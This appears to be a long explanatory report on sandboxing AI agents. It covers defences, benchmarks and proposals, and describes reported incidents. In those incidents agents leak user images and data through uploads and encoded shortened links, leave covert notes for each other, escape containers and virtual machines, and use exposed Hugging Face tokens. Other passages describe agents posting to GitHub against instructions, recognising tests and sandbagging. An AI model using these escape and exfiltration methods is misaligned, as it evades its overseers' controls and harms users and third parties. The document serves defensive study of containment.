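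Rate limits reduce the number of messages an agent can send. At 100 visits a day and 10 bits a visit, an agent can send 125 bytes a day, so the 12.5 kilobytes would take 100 days. It could still send the encryption key on the first morning. The limit also has to apply to all the agents combined, because a thousand agents with 100 visits each could send 125 kilobytes a day.

### Leaked images and encoded links

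In a 25 September 2026 update to its running account, *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, OpenAI disclosed that agents in its research environment had sent training and evaluation data to outside services, including images that ChatGPT users had provided. According to PetaPixel's *OpenAI Says Agents Leaked 53 Private Images From ChatGPT Users* (2026), the company said it had so far found 53 cases in which agents posted such images to image-hosting sites "as links that weren't publicly listed". Search engines did not show these links, but anyone who had one could open it.

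OpenAI said that this was not an appropriate use of the data and that the hosting companies had removed most of the images. OpenAI had separated the images from account information before using them in training, which was meant to protect the users but also left the company unable to tell those users what had happened. According to Clubic, the images came from accounts whose owners had not opted out of training and went online before OpenAI tightened its controls in August, and the vast majority of the data the agents sent had nothing to do with users. OpenAI has not said whether the images showed real people.

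The leak shows how much the type of interface matters. If the images averaged a megabyte each, sending all 53 through 100-character addresses would have taken about 700,000 requests, compared with 53 by upload. An operator could therefore make such a leak much harder by blocking uploads, even if page requests still carry some information. Keeping private images out of a sandbox whose agents can contact outside services would be safer still, but then the agents couldn't train on them.

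On the same day, the *New York Times* published a claim about a less direct way of storing data, which Oreskovic (2026) summarises for Fortune in *OpenAI rogue agents leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users*. According to research by the startup Parse, OpenAI's agents created nearly a million shortened web links in July. The links contained encoded pieces of data that could work as a computer program once combined. The programs were supposed to help the agents get past captchas, the puzzles that websites use to block automated visitors.

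A link-shortening service stores a long web address and gives out a short one that leads to it. Since a long address can contain almost any text, the service can also store data for whoever submits it. A million links with 100 freely chosen characters each could hold 75 megabytes in total, but Oreskovic gives no figure for how much data the links actually held. The claim about their purpose is Parse's interpretation and is harder to establish than the number of links.

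If Parse is right, checking requests one at a time would not have been enough, because a single link would have looked like a web address ending in meaningless characters, as a large share of web addresses do. A monitor would have had a better chance of noticing that the agents were creating hundreds of thousands of these links.

### Pages that redirect the agent

Incoming information can change what an agent does as well as what it knows. In a prompt injection, someone places text where a model will read it, worded so that the model follows it as an instruction. For example, a page of rainfall figures might include an instruction, invisible to human readers, for any AI system to ignore its user and do something else.

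The harm from prompt injection depends on the interface. An agent confined to a stored copy of the web may give a wrong answer, while one in a logged-in browser may forward somebody's email. Willison, who named prompt injection in 2022, has argued that an attacker can steal data when an agent has access to private information, is exposed to text from strangers, and has a way to send something out. Even a page request can send something out, so most agents that browse the live web already meet the last two conditions.

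Anthropic measured the risk in a browser extension that lets Claude click and type on web pages. *Piloting Claude for Chrome* (2025) reports 123 test cases covering 29 kinds of attack. The attacks succeeded 23.6 per cent of the time without Anthropic's new safeguards and 11.2 per cent with them. By November 2025, Anthropic had reduced the rate to about 1 per cent for a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, against a simulated attacker that adapted its approach, but said this was still a meaningful risk. Anthropic was testing its own product, and the tests cover only the attacks it thought to try.

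A low average can also hide correlated failures. Copies of the same model share the same weaknesses, so a page that redirects one copy will probably redirect many of the others. An attacker who can buy access to the model can try different wordings in private and publish only the one that works.

The agents on the German wiki influenced each other in a similar way, though none seems to have meant the others harm. One agent posted a technique for getting around OpenAI's network restrictions, and 14 minutes later another claimed to have used it. Training could make agents more open to such advice. If notes from strangers often contain correct answers, agents that follow them earn more reward, and a model that learns to rely on helpful notes may also follow hostile ones.

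One defence is to separate reading from acting. A model with no other permissions reads the web page and fills in fixed fields, such as a year and a rainfall total in millimetres. Ordinary software checks that the fields contain only numbers and passes them to a second model, which has the user's permissions but is never given the page. A hostile page could still supply a false rainfall figure, but it could no longer pass the second model an instruction to forward the user's email.

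## Can a system be kept from learning about the world outside its sandbox?

Operators can also reduce the danger by controlling what a system knows. A system that has never come across people, computers or networks has no reason to write a persuasive message or look for a flaw in a server, and wouldn't know how to. Tierra's programs were roughly this ignorant, since all they could sense of the real network was how fast Tierra ran on other machines. Blind search might still find a gap in the sandbox by accident, but ignorance should make each attempt less likely to succeed. Several people have proposed keeping much more capable systems equally ignorant.

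### Raising agents in a simulated world

Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI on LessWrong, has proposed raising and testing agents in a "simbox", a simulated world whose inhabitants know nothing of ours. He thought this world could have medieval technology. Agents who had never heard of computers would be unlikely to suspect that they lived in one, so researchers could watch how they treated each other without the agents changing their behavior for observers.

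In 2022 Cannell argued that nobody should accept a claim that an agent is safe without a large set of records showing how agents of the same design behaved in such worlds. He regarded this as a minimum requirement. Much of his proposal resembled what AI companies were already doing when they trained agents in games. He wanted them to share standard worlds and safety tests while competing on agent design. He also wanted them to take more care to keep facts about our world out of the training worlds as agents became more capable.

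One reader replied that developers can safely make a simulation as realistic as they like if they erase everything the agent learned during the test. Cannell answered that an agent that realises it is in a simulation could invalidate any test of its ethics. He was also treating the agent's whole upbringing as the test, so the agent would have to remain unaware of the simulation throughout. The world could be as detailed as anyone wanted, provided the details did not reveal that it was simulated.

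Keeping a system ignorant of the outside world is demanding for the people who build its simulated one. They have to supply a language, and English is full of words like "download" and "film star" that hint at a world outside. They also have to write a simulator without visible faults. An agent that noticed objects changing when nobody was near them might investigate, as a physicist would, and learn a lot about the simulator, even without a word for it. Faults can affect even systems that don't reason. The simulated swimmers in Lehman and colleagues' collection exploited errors in arithmetic, and Ofria's digital organisms evolved to behave differently in his test environment without understanding that they were being tested.

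A simbox agent would also be useless for most paid work, because it wouldn't know where Kenya is or how to install a statistics package. The simbox gives the developer evidence about a design. To get a useful agent, the developer must then either teach the tested agent about our world or train a new agent of the same design on real data.

It is hard to know how far evidence from a simbox applies to an agent that knows about the outside world. Suppose 300 agents of one design grow up in a simbox and none of them betrays its companions. If the true rate of betrayal were 1 per cent, the chance of seeing none would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent, so the developer can be fairly confident that the rate is below 1 per cent. But this applies only to agents with the same kind of upbringing. An informed agent has opportunities that an agent raised as a medieval villager lacks, such as copying itself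 or tampering with the software that scores it. Designers could add rough equivalents to the simbox, such as a spell that duplicates whoever casts it. But an agent that never abuses the spell might still copy its own weights, and the developer can't tell from the simbox alone whether it would.

An educated agent would also learn that everything it had known was a simulation, which would give it an excellent reason to suspect that the next world was one too.

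### Training only on science and mathematics

A simpler plan is to leave people out of the training data. In 2020 the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger described STEM AI, a proposal to train a model only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics. Developers would also use transparency tools, which examine what a model is computing, to check that it isn't reasoning about anything outside its sandbox. A model without a detailed picture of human behaviour should be much worse at deceiving people. The researchers Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant had already argued at greater length for avoiding models of humans.

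Such a model could do valuable work, particularly where a machine can check the answers, as with the formal proofs discussed earlier. But it would still learn something about its makers. The range of problems reflects what they care about and what technology they have, and counting in tens might hint that they have ten fingers. The developer also has to decide which sciences are safe to include, since computer science teaches a model about machines like the one it runs on, and chemistry includes poisons.

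Critics on LessWrong also raised the problem of competition. One developer might keep its own model ignorant of people, but another might build an unrestricted one the following year. A supporter answered that this kind of sandboxing reduces performance so little that even selfish developers would adopt it. Another reader pointed out that this stops being true once a developer wants help with medicine, which requires data about human bodies and often about what patients say and do.

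### davidad's argument about side channels

Choosing a system's data carefully would not keep it from learning about the world if it could also learn from the computer it runs on. A side channel is a way a computer's physical workings reveal information, such as through timing or electrical noise. Security engineers generally assume they can't close every side channel. David Dalrymple, a researcher known online as davidad, argued in *Side-channels* (2022) that this assumption is correct for information leaking out but not for information leaking in.

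Someone outside a computer can spy on it with any physical instrument, such as a sensitive microphone or a magnetic sensor, but a program inside has only the instruments the computer provides. If the program is deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always produce the same result, and the computer runs it correctly, nothing outside the computer can affect the result except through those inputs.

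Suppose two worlds are identical except that only one has influenza. If developers in both worlds train a model on the same data with the same deterministic program, they get the same weights, so nothing in the weights can show which world the model is in. The model might imagine a disease like influenza, but it couldn't know that one existed.

Information theory has a general version of this. Let W be a fact about the world, X the training inputs and Y the finished model, and let I(W; X) be the number of bits that X reveals about W on average. If training depends only on X, then

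I(W; Y) ≤ I(W; X)

so the model can't contain more information about the world than its inputs did. If the inputs would be equally likely whatever the truth about W, both sides are zero.

davidad set two conditions for keeping a task-specific AI from learning particular facts about, say, human psychology or virology. The first is that the inputs must be just as likely in an alternative universe where "octopus minds made of organosilicon" built the AI and atoms work differently. A program that learns the board game Go by playing against itself comes close. A simulator of randomly shaped objects obeying Newton's laws would be more useful to engineers, at somewhat greater risk. He noted that the standard collections of web text and video are nowhere near this careful.

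His second condition is that the sandbox must give the program no clock, network functions or source of randomness, and must use error-correcting memory. He didn't expect AI companies to meet either condition by default, and urged people at those companies to press for at least one.

### How well the argument survives its critics

Readers of *Side-channels* challenged the second condition in several ways. One pointed out that even a deterministic program can reveal something about the hardware through rounding. For example, if a computer that keeps only three significant digits adds 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 from left to right, it rounds 100.4 down to 100 twice and gets 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it rounds 100.8 up to 101. When a program adds up a long list, the order of the additions can depend on how the computer divides the work among its processors, so the total can contain clues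 about that division.

davidad replied that any civilisation would probably arrive at binary arithmetic of roughly this kind, so the clues say little about ours. His critic answered that every design decision reveals a few more bits, and nobody knows how many an AI would need. The critic seems right that these bits exist. In terms of the inequality, the arithmetic is part of the training procedure, and the procedure was designed in our world. But rounding errors could at most help a system guess what sort of processor it is running on. They couldn't teach it virology.

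Another reader raised Spectre, a family of processor flaws that let a program infer data from parts of memory it shouldn't be able to read. davidad said that such attacks need something unpredictable to measure, usually time, so a program with nothing unpredictable to measure couldn't carry them out. The reader thought this was a bit circular, because removing all unpredictability obviously keeps information out, and the hard part is removing it. A flaw in the memory chips might give a program a crude timer that the designers didn't know about.

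Random hardware errors are a smaller worry. davidad cited a US government study that found between 0.2 and 20 memory faults per billion device-hours in large computing clusters, and an estimate that training GPT-3 took one to three million device-hours. Multiplying these gives between 0.0002 and 0.06 expected faults for the run. A run using 100 times the upper estimate would have between 0.06 and 6 expected faults. Because the errors would be random, they would also carry no useful information about life on Earth.

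A follow-up post, *I've updated towards AI boxing being surprisingly easy* (2022), goes further. It predicts zero probability that an AI would learn virology from data that didn't include it, and claims that the remaining random errors could not break the sandbox even in theory. The second claim doesn't follow, because an error can switch off a check without giving the program any information, much as GenProg's program deleted the answer files with no information about their purpose. The post also says that performance would not suffer. This may be true of computing speed, but a model trained on octopus-proof data can't do most of what people want from an AI.

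Running large models deterministically takes deliberate work, particularly on graphics processors, which do many calculations at once and may finish them in a different order each time. davidad thought this could be done without a noticeable loss of speed. He pointed to blockchain smart contracts, programs that must produce identical results on the many computers that run them independently. His post has no comparable evidence that anyone can make the data clean enough while keeping the model useful, which looks like the harder condition.

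Even if both conditions hold, they restrict only the system's inputs. davidad accepted that the output could influence the people who read it in ways that would be hard to notice. A model with little information about the outside world would at least be poorly equipped to use that influence.

### What a browser does to these plans

A live web connection breaks both of davidad's conditions, ignorance and determinism. The pages are full of facts about people, and the time each one takes to arrive gives the program a rough clock. A stored copy of the web can restore determinism, because the operator can replay the same pages in the same order, but the program can still learn about people from those pages.

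Cannell objected to this shortcut before browsing agents were common. He had heard John Carmack, a game programmer working on AGI, wonder whether an AI would need a simulated world with virtual television screens, or whether one could just give it video and a browser directly. Cannell thought Carmack wasn't really considering the risk of letting a potentially dangerous AGI read the internet.

The objection comes too late for today's agents, because their developers start with language models trained on vast amounts of web text, which covers psychology, network security and the literature on AI escape. Disconnecting such a model keeps it from learning new facts but doesn't remove the ones already in its weights. Cannell's plan therefore applies only to systems that developers train from scratch. It suits an evolving population better than a language model, unless developers use a language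 model to propose the mutations, as Zhang and colleagues did.

An operator can still try to hide facts that were never on the web or are newer than the training data, such as who is running the agent and how the scorer works. According to METR, most of OpenAI's attacking agents sought information about the scorer, so even this limited secrecy would be useful.

### What an agent found out about AISI

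Even facts like these are hard to hide. OpenClaw, an open-source coding agent, identified AISI from inside one of AISI's sandboxes, although it started with almost no outside network access. AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?* explains how it did so.

The agent worked largely from ordinary technical details. It found the institute's name in the sandbox's network settings and in security certificates, the files that servers present to prove their identity. It inferred an employee's full name from a username in another setting. It identified the cloud provider from hardware identifiers and version numbers, and its own configuration files showed how the institute handled its requests to language models. The most revealing item was a list of more than a thousand customised models, returned by a single request. The agent used their names to reconstruct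 an accurate history of the institute's research themes.

After each round of prompting, AISI tried to remove the clues, and the agent repeatedly found more inventive ways to recover the same information. In one round, the researchers added a proxy that showed the agent only dummy addresses and access keys. But the proxy left other routes open, so the agent connected directly to services outside the sandbox and read the institute's name from their certificates. Certificates are particularly hard to hide because their purpose is to identify a server.

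These facts could pose a risk because many of AISI's tests need outside services that the institute doesn't control, such as code repositories. An agent could include what it has learned in a request to one of them, either because of a prompt injection or through its own reasoning, and a single web address is long enough to hold an employee's name.

One experiment with one agent can't show how often this happens. The researchers had asked the agent to find out how and why they had deployed it, and an agent working on rainfall figures might never look at its network settings. But OpenAI's agents explored their surroundings without any such request when their tools failed. The agent in the experiment also relied on what it already knew, combining the clues with its knowledge of AISI's work to conclude that it was in a sandboxed test. A system raised in a simbox could have read the same certificate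 and learned only that some servers had an unfamiliar string of letters attached.

### When an agent recognises a test

An agent that knows it is being tested may behave differently than in ordinary use. Suppose an agent would misuse its access in 5 per cent of real tasks, but recognises nine tests out of ten and behaves perfectly in those. Testers will measure a misuse rate of 0.5 per cent, a tenth of the true rate. Running more tests of the same kind will make this estimate more precise without correcting the error.

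The agent might also deliberately do badly on tests to appear less capable, which researchers call sandbagging. Selection could produce something similar even if the agent doesn't intend it. If developers discard every version that scores too high on a test of hacking ability, any version that happens to perform poorly in tests but well elsewhere will remain.

Removing more clues may not solve this. AISI notes that an empty environment can itself suggest a test, since real computers contain old files and half-finished work. Testers could add realistic files to the sandbox, but they would have to keep inventing new ones, because a learning system that sees the same files in every run may come to recognise them. They could also compare the agent's behaviour in tests with records of its real use. That is a better check on whether the tests are representative, but it is possible only after the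 agent has had a chance to do harm.

### When an agent takes the real world for a simulation

A system that mistakes the real world for a sandbox can hurt people directly. During a test in July 2026, agents at AISI acted against real people and organisations. In a report quoted by Willison, the institute says it is uncertain how far the model recognised that they were real. Anthropic's models had been told that they had no internet access when they broke into three organisations' systems.

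An agent can mistake a real system for a simulation even when it reasons sensibly from its experience. Suppose 999 out of every 1,000 hacking tasks it encounters are simulated. It then notices a detail, such as a customer's complaint, that is 100 times as likely to appear on a real system as on a simulated one. The odds that the system is real rise from 1:999 to 100:999, which is still a probability of only about 9 per cent.

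A nine per cent chance that the target is real should be more than enough to make the agent stop. If the target is simulated, stopping loses one test result, while attacking a real company could do serious damage. But reinforcement learning in simulated environments doesn't train the agent to stop on its own, because every attack there is harmless and stopping earns no reward. More realistic simulations give testers a better measure of how the agent would behave outside, but they can make the problem worse by rewarding the agent for attacking things that look exactly like real companies.

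Operators can use a proxy that permits connections only to the computers in the exercise. The proxy will stop an attack on a real company whether or not the agent thinks the company is real.

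## How is a sandbox built, and what does each layer stop?

A proxy can stop an attack on a real company only if the other layers of the sandbox keep the agent from getting around it. Engineers use several layers, an approach they call defence in depth, because any layer may have an undiscovered flaw.

The model usually runs outside the sandbox. In Inspect, AISI's testing software, a controller outside the sandbox runs the model's commands inside it and returns the results. When the research agent installs a statistics package, the package goes into the sandbox, but the model's weights stay on another server. Code that breaks out doesn't take the model with it, although it could then attack that server. The programs in an evolving population run inside the sandbox, so a breakout could release the programs themselves.

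### Process limits and containers

The innermost layer restricts a single running program. The operating system can cap the program's memory and running time, and block any request that isn't on a short list of permitted ones. It can block attempts to open a network connection, for example. This stops a faulty script from filling the machine's memory or reading files it doesn't need. The protection relies on the kernel, which enforces the limits. The limits slow the program only slightly, but ordinary software may fail if it needs something the list leaves out.

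A container hides the rest of the machine from a group of programs. Its isolation depends on the kernel it shares with the host and on whoever chose its settings. Containers run most software unchanged, and many open-source agents have no stronger isolation.

*Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain et al., 2026) tests how well models break out of containers. Its benchmark, SandboxEscapeBench, puts each container inside a virtual machine and hides a short text in a file on that machine, outside the container. The model is instructed to escape and read the file, but isn't told which weakness makes this possible. A model that escapes the container is still inside the virtual machine, which has no known flaws and holds nothing of value.

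Of the 18 tasks, four concern the software that manages groups of containers, eight concern the software that runs a single container and its settings, and six concern the kernel. Some of the weaknesses are careless settings, such as giving a container far more privileges than it needs, and others are published flaws in old software. The easiest task would take a security professional less than ten minutes, and the hardest would take an hour or two.

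The first models made five attempts at each task. GPT-5 succeeded in 50 per cent of its attempts, Claude Opus 4.5 in 49 per cent, GPT-5.2 in 27 per cent and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 in 18 per cent. GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 both succeeded in 40 per cent of attempts at medium-difficulty tasks and in none at the two hardest levels. Many attempts cost about a dollar. GPT-5.2's score probably understates its ability, because in 92 per cent of its failures it stopped before its budget ran out.

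In March 2026 AISI reported that no model had solved the hardest tasks. Within two months Claude Mythos Preview had solved every task at least once in five attempts. It was allowed 100 million tokens (pieces of text) per attempt, 40 times the original budget, so the improvement is not all due to the model. In each of its 14 failed attempts, it had crashed its own sandbox. If it made all five attempts at every task, 90 in total, its success rate was about 84 per cent.

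A benchmark of known weaknesses can't show how often a model would escape from a container with no known weaknesses. The designers put a documented flaw in every task, and the models may have read about it in training. Finding the flaw was also much of the difficulty. Opus 4.5's success on hard tasks roughly doubled when the researchers told it which weakness to look for. A flaw that nobody has described should be harder to find. On the other hand, the designers made ordinary mistakes even though they were building a test of sandbox security. Models found four unintended ways out, including default login details that still worked on the virtual machine.

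### Virtual machines

A virtual machine runs its own operating system, which takes up memory, rather than sharing the real computer's kernel. It relies on the hypervisor, the software that shares the real computer among virtual ones, and on simulated devices such as network cards. Marchand and colleagues cite advice from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that treats a hypervisor as the bare minimum, with a container inside it.

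The test behind Schneier's warning about virtual machines shows why the minimum may not be enough. In Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026), a researcher, whom CyberInsider names as Artem Dinaburg, describes giving OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber a virtual machine on his own Linux computer and telling it to read a file outside that virtual machine. By his count, the model escaped three times, and he updated the computer after each of the first two escapes.

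After about an hour, the agent crashed the whole computer using a kernel flaw disclosed a few weeks earlier. It had not read the file, but Dinaburg counts this as an escape because he is sure the attack would have worked with more revision. On the updated system, the agent got out by combining two flaws in a networking library. The library's developers had fixed both, but the fixes had not reached Dinaburg's version of Linux. After he rebuilt the virtual-machine software from the latest source code, the agent worked for about 12 hours and got out through a chain of four flaws, three of them previously unknown.

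Trail of Bits doesn't say how many attempts the agent made, so its success rate is unknown. The test involved one computer, and Dinaburg had told the agent to escape and let it look up code and research papers. He had also switched off some of the processor's protections, though the agent's attempt to exploit this was too unreliable to use. The test shows that a capable agent can escape from an ordinary virtual machine in about a working day, at least when told to.

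This is a concern for SandboxEscapeBench, whose outer layer is also a virtual machine. An escape from the container is harmless only while the model can't also break out of the virtual machine, and some of the newer models' attacks on the container had already crashed the virtual machine.

A microVM is a stripped-down virtual machine with fewer simulated devices to attack. Dinaburg's agent also tried to escape from Firecracker, a microVM built for security. The agent crashed the computer again but did not escape, though he thinks it might have with more time. OpenAI made microVMs compulsory for its research containers after the Hugging Face intrusion. Docker, which is best known for containers, also runs coding agents in microVMs, according to its *Isolation layers*.

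### Separate hardware

Developers can also give the agent a physical computer of its own. A breakout then doesn't expose other customers' work, and the agent can't spy on them through shared memory or processor speed. The computer's firmware (its built-in software) and every cable still have to be trustworthy. Idle computers are expensive, and testers can run fewer copies of the agent at once.

With the network cable removed as well, the computer is air-gapped. Babcock and colleagues warned in 2016 that developers may find an air gap inconvenient and create unintended connections to work around it. They also pointed out that an air gap doesn't protect the test itself. An agent that can alter its test results or the computer's firmware can do so offline.

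### Network rules and the proxy

METR's *Sandbox Network Isolation* describes how Hawk, the system METR uses to run agents, limits their network access. A sandbox on Hawk has no internet access unless somebody grants it. In the strict setting, a proxy outside the sandbox passes requests only to named websites, and in most cases only requests that fetch something. An agent can therefore copy code from GitHub but not upload any. The proxy also refuses private addresses, so the agent can't use it to reach computers inside METR's network.

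Network rules stop unplanned contact, but they depend on the proxy's software and on every permitted website. Even a request that only fetches a page can send data out or change something.

The proxy also makes the sandbox less realistic. In one configuration, it answers every address lookup with a stand-in address, and a search for open services finds every port open. That would be strange on the real internet, so an agent could take it as a sign that it is in a sandbox.

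### Package copies and credentials

If the operator keeps local copies of software packages, the agent doesn't have to contact public collections. The operator can also lock the versions, so that nobody can slip in a malicious update later. The sandbox then relies on whoever chose the packages and on any server that supplies them. A read-only folder gives an agent very little to attack, while a server that fetches missing packages on demand is a complicated program with an internet connection. OpenAI's package server was the way out in the Hugging Face intrusion, after OpenAI's other network controls had blocked an agent. Jason Keirstead, an executive at the security firm LangGuard AI, told The Stack that the agents' access to such a server was "entirely unnecessary". With a read-only folder, however, a missing package can make an ordinary task impossible.

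Passwords and access keys should stay outside the sandbox. Hawk's controller makes all the calls to the language model, and the sandbox holds neither the key nor the address of the service. According to a University of Cambridge guide to Docker's product, when somebody signs in to Claude from inside the sandbox, the login token stays on the host. This keeps the agent from leaking the keys, but it can still misuse whatever the controller does on its behalf.

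The controller also becomes a target. AISI has considered that an agent's output might attack Inspect's own code. Docker warns of a broader risk, because some tool servers (programs that give the agent extra abilities) run on the user's real computer, and the user has to trust them as part of it. Keeping keys outside the sandbox causes little slowdown, though it takes work to set up.

### Erasing, recording and stopping

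After each run, the operator can delete the virtual machine and start the next run from a clean copy. This removes files, accounts and programs the agent left behind, if the master copy is clean and the agent never changed the firmware. Resetting the machine also makes long projects harder to test. An evolving population can't start afresh each time, but the operator can move only its programs' code to a new machine and delete everything else, although any harmful behaviour in the code will move too.

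A log helps stop an attack only if the agent can't edit it and somebody acts on it. On 27 June 2026, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI that something was searching its research network for open services. Staff traced the activity to agents in a cybersecurity test and advised that there was no need to stop the run. A week later, the package server failed under the agents' traffic. The main burden of logging is that it needs attention from people who can tell an attack from an odd-looking test.

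An automatic shutdown removes the delay. Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017), in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, distinguished technical tripwires, which react to events such as code running where it shouldn't, from semantic tripwires, which react to what a system is thinking. They did not think anyone could design semantic tripwires yet. Developers can now monitor a model's chain of thought, which is a partial semantic tripwire as long as the written reasoning reflects what the model is doing.

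A shutdown relies on a detector and a switch that the agent can't disable, and false alarms will stop some runs in which the agent did nothing wrong. A false-alarm rate of 1 per cent would stop 1,000 of every 100,000 such runs. Babcock and colleagues feared that developers would ignore or disable a tripwire that seemed to go off for no reason.

### What the early guidelines asked for

In 2016 Babcock and colleagues set six requirements for a container in which people could test an AGI. Current practice meets them unevenly.

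| Requirement | Practice in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Block unintended channels | Partly met. METR denies network access by default, but permitted websites can still receive data. |
| Protect logs from the system under test | Mostly met where a controller outside the sandbox keeps the record, though a disguised command can still mislead a reader. |
| Provide reliable tripwires | Partly met. OpenAI had alarms, but its June alert did not stop the run. |
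| Make runs reproducible | Rarely met. Live web pages change, and large models seldom run deterministically. |
| Reset everything afterwards | Met for files when each run gets a new virtual machine, but training deliberately keeps changes to the weights. |
| Isolate tests from each other | Met in Hawk, which blocks traffic between runs. OpenAI's shared package server broke this rule. |

They also sorted containment measures by how much they burden a project. Light measures, such as virtual machines and firewalls, are cheap and convenient. Medium measures slow a project noticeably, and heavy ones, such as allowing only yes-or-no answers, severely limit what the AI can do. They expected competing developers to refuse heavy containment. Most of the measures above are light by their definition. In 2017 they thought light measures were unlikely to hold a superintelligence but useful against weaker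 systems. They had already found that every major sandboxing product they looked at had suffered critical flaws within the previous two years.

They imagined the AGI running inside the container, where it would need graphics processors, and they foresaw a difficulty because the software that controls those processors is complicated and hard to isolate. That difficulty is now smaller, because the research agent's model runs outside its sandbox, so the sandbox needs no graphics processor.

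### How layers fail together

Babcock and colleagues advised developers to combine different kinds of layer, because layers of the same kind tend to have the same weaknesses. The arithmetic supports them. Suppose a sandbox has three layers, each of which fails in one run in 100. If the failures are independent, all three fail together with probability

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001

or once in a million runs. Now suppose that in one run in 1,000 a single fault disables all three. The total becomes

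0.001 + 0.999 × 0.000001 ≈ 0.001001

or about one in 1,000. Over 100,000 runs, the operator should expect about 100 escapes, whereas the independent layers alone would give a one-in-ten chance of even a single escape. Making every layer ten times as reliable would barely change the total. Halving the rate of the shared fault would halve it.

The Linux kernel is an obvious candidate for a fault shared by several layers. It enforces the process limits and the container, and in Dinaburg's set-up part of the hypervisor also ran inside the host's kernel. Two of the four flaws his agent used in its last escape were in the host's kernel. The agent also crashed the computer through kernel flaws when it attacked Firecracker, so changing the virtual-machine software did not give him a fully independent layer.

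Layers can also fail together without a clever attack. One administrator's password may open the proxy, the logs and the hypervisor. One setting may control several layers. In Hawk, the strict level changes both the network rules and the type of isolation around the agent. Somebody who forgets to choose it may lose both protections, because at the standard level a task's containers can share the host's kernel. Hawk reduces the danger by refusing to start when some of its settings contradict each other, which is safer than GitLab's practice of continuing without the sandbox. If a copy of the agent's model monitors the logs, the same misleading text may fool both the agent and the monitor.

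The calculation also assumes that the agent keeps no progress between runs. An agent with a one-in-100 chance of breaking each of three layers needs a million runs on average to break all three in a single run. If it can save its progress after each layer, it needs about 100 runs per layer, or 300 in all. OpenAI's agents saved progress by leaving notes on the package server. Erasing state and stopping a run at the first breach therefore add far more protection than their own failure rates suggest, because they keep the agent from attacking the layers one at a time.

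### A design for the research agent

The agent from the opening section needs rainfall figures, a statistics package, somewhere to run its calculation and a way to return an answer. A reasonable design runs each question in a new microVM, with a container and process limits inside it, on a server that holds nothing else of value. A flaw in the kernel or the microVM could still let the agent take over that server, so a different machine should enforce the network rules.

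A proxy on this second machine lets the agent request web pages from the Kenyan weather service and a few climate databases, up to 200 times per question. A firewall beyond the proxy allows the same sites but has a different administrator, so an agent that took over the proxy could still reach only those sites. The agent could leak data in the addresses it requests, and at 75 bytes per address, 200 requests would carry out 15 kilobytes. The best precaution is to give the agent only the question and public data, so that it has nothing worth leaking. A hostile page could still mislead the agent, and a request might change something on a poorly designed website.

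A separate machine prepares a read-only folder of statistics packages. A package may still contain malicious code, which would run with the agent's permissions. If a package is missing, the agent can end the run by naming it, and the company accepts that result. This reduces the temptation to cheat on an impossible task, but somebody has to check the agent's claims, or training may produce an agent that gives up too easily.

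A controller outside the sandbox holds the key to the language model and passes commands in. Its weak point is that text coming back from the sandbox could exploit a flaw in the controller's software. The controller should therefore treat this text only as data, cap its length and have no access to the company's other systems.

The answer is a short text with a table of figures and their sources. Before anyone relies on the figures, a person checks some of them against the sources. This check would not catch errors in the other figures or a biased choice of sources.

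The log goes to a machine that accepts new entries but no deletions. A program there forcibly shuts down the microVM after an hour, or sooner if the proxy has refused 20 requests. This shutdown would not stop an attack that uses only permitted requests and finishes within the hour.

The operator deletes the microVM after every question. If the company is training the model, it holds back each weight update until someone has reviewed the runs that the program stopped. A trick that earned a reward without setting off the alarm would still carry over into the next version.

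## How have AI agents got out of sandboxes that were meant to be closed?

Most of the documented breakouts happened at OpenAI. After July 2026, the company searched millions of past runs for misbehaviour and published much of what it found. Companies that have searched less will have less to report, so the record doesn't prove that OpenAI builds worse sandboxes than its competitors.

### An accident in 2024 and an invited escape in 2026

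OpenAI described an early case in the September 2024 system card (a public account of a model's testing) for o1, its first model trained to reason at length. The agent was taking a hacking test in which it had to break into a second container and read a secret text, but that container failed to start. The agent searched the test's internal network and found that a misconfiguration had left the software that manages the containers open. It used this software to start a new copy of the second container that displayed the secret. OpenAI considered this benign, but a broken task and an exposed support service led to much worse behaviour in 2026.

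In April 2026 Anthropic reported that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had escaped from a sandbox during a test. The sandbox allowed contact with only a few chosen services, and the testers had told the model to get out and send a message to the researcher in charge. The model gained general access to the internet and emailed the researcher. It then posted details of its method on several obscure public websites, which nobody had asked it to do.

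The escape showed that the model could get out, but the testers had requested it, so it isn't evidence that the model would do so on its own initiative. The posts are some evidence of its initiative, because the model treated permission to break one rule as covering other actions that it thought would demonstrate its success.

### A result posted to GitHub

On 20 July 2026, OpenAI described a model that could pursue one objective for a long time. When a sandbox blocked it, the model often kept trying and sometimes looked for ways to act outside the sandbox, whereas earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user.

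In one internal test, the model worked on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It found a significant improvement, a new schedule for reducing the size of weight updates during training. OpenAI had told it to post its results only on Slack, a workplace messaging service, but it followed the contest's instructions and submitted them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code.

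The contest's organisers meant no harm, but the effect resembled a prompt injection because text from an outside source overrode the operator's instruction. Publishing a training trick was a mild outcome, but the same confusion could have exposed something OpenAI needed to keep private.

### Ten weeks of warnings

On the day OpenAI disclosed the GitHub case, it worked out that its agents had probably broken into Hugging Face. The agents had been taking ExploitGym, the cybersecurity test with 898 tasks. Each task gives an agent a program with a known vulnerability, which the agent has to exploit to obtain a "flag", a piece of text that proves it got in. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that block hacking in its public products.

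Each agent's container was inside a virtual machine. It had no direct internet access and no approved way to contact the other agents, but it could reach the package server, which was connected to the internet.

OpenAI traces the first known misuse of the server to 20 April, when an agent saved a file of its own there. Agents began leaving notes for each other on 12 May. On 26 May, agents exploited a flaw to make the server forward web requests to outside addresses. The same day, agents doing unrelated work with controlled web access found six exposed Hugging Face login tokens and used the site to host a small relay program. OpenAI has no evidence linking this activity to the July attack, but the activity shows that its agents were already using other people's Hugging Face accounts.

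In late May, an internal team at OpenAI saw an agent use the message board and get forbidden internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the people who led the response in July did not know that the board existed or understand its significance.

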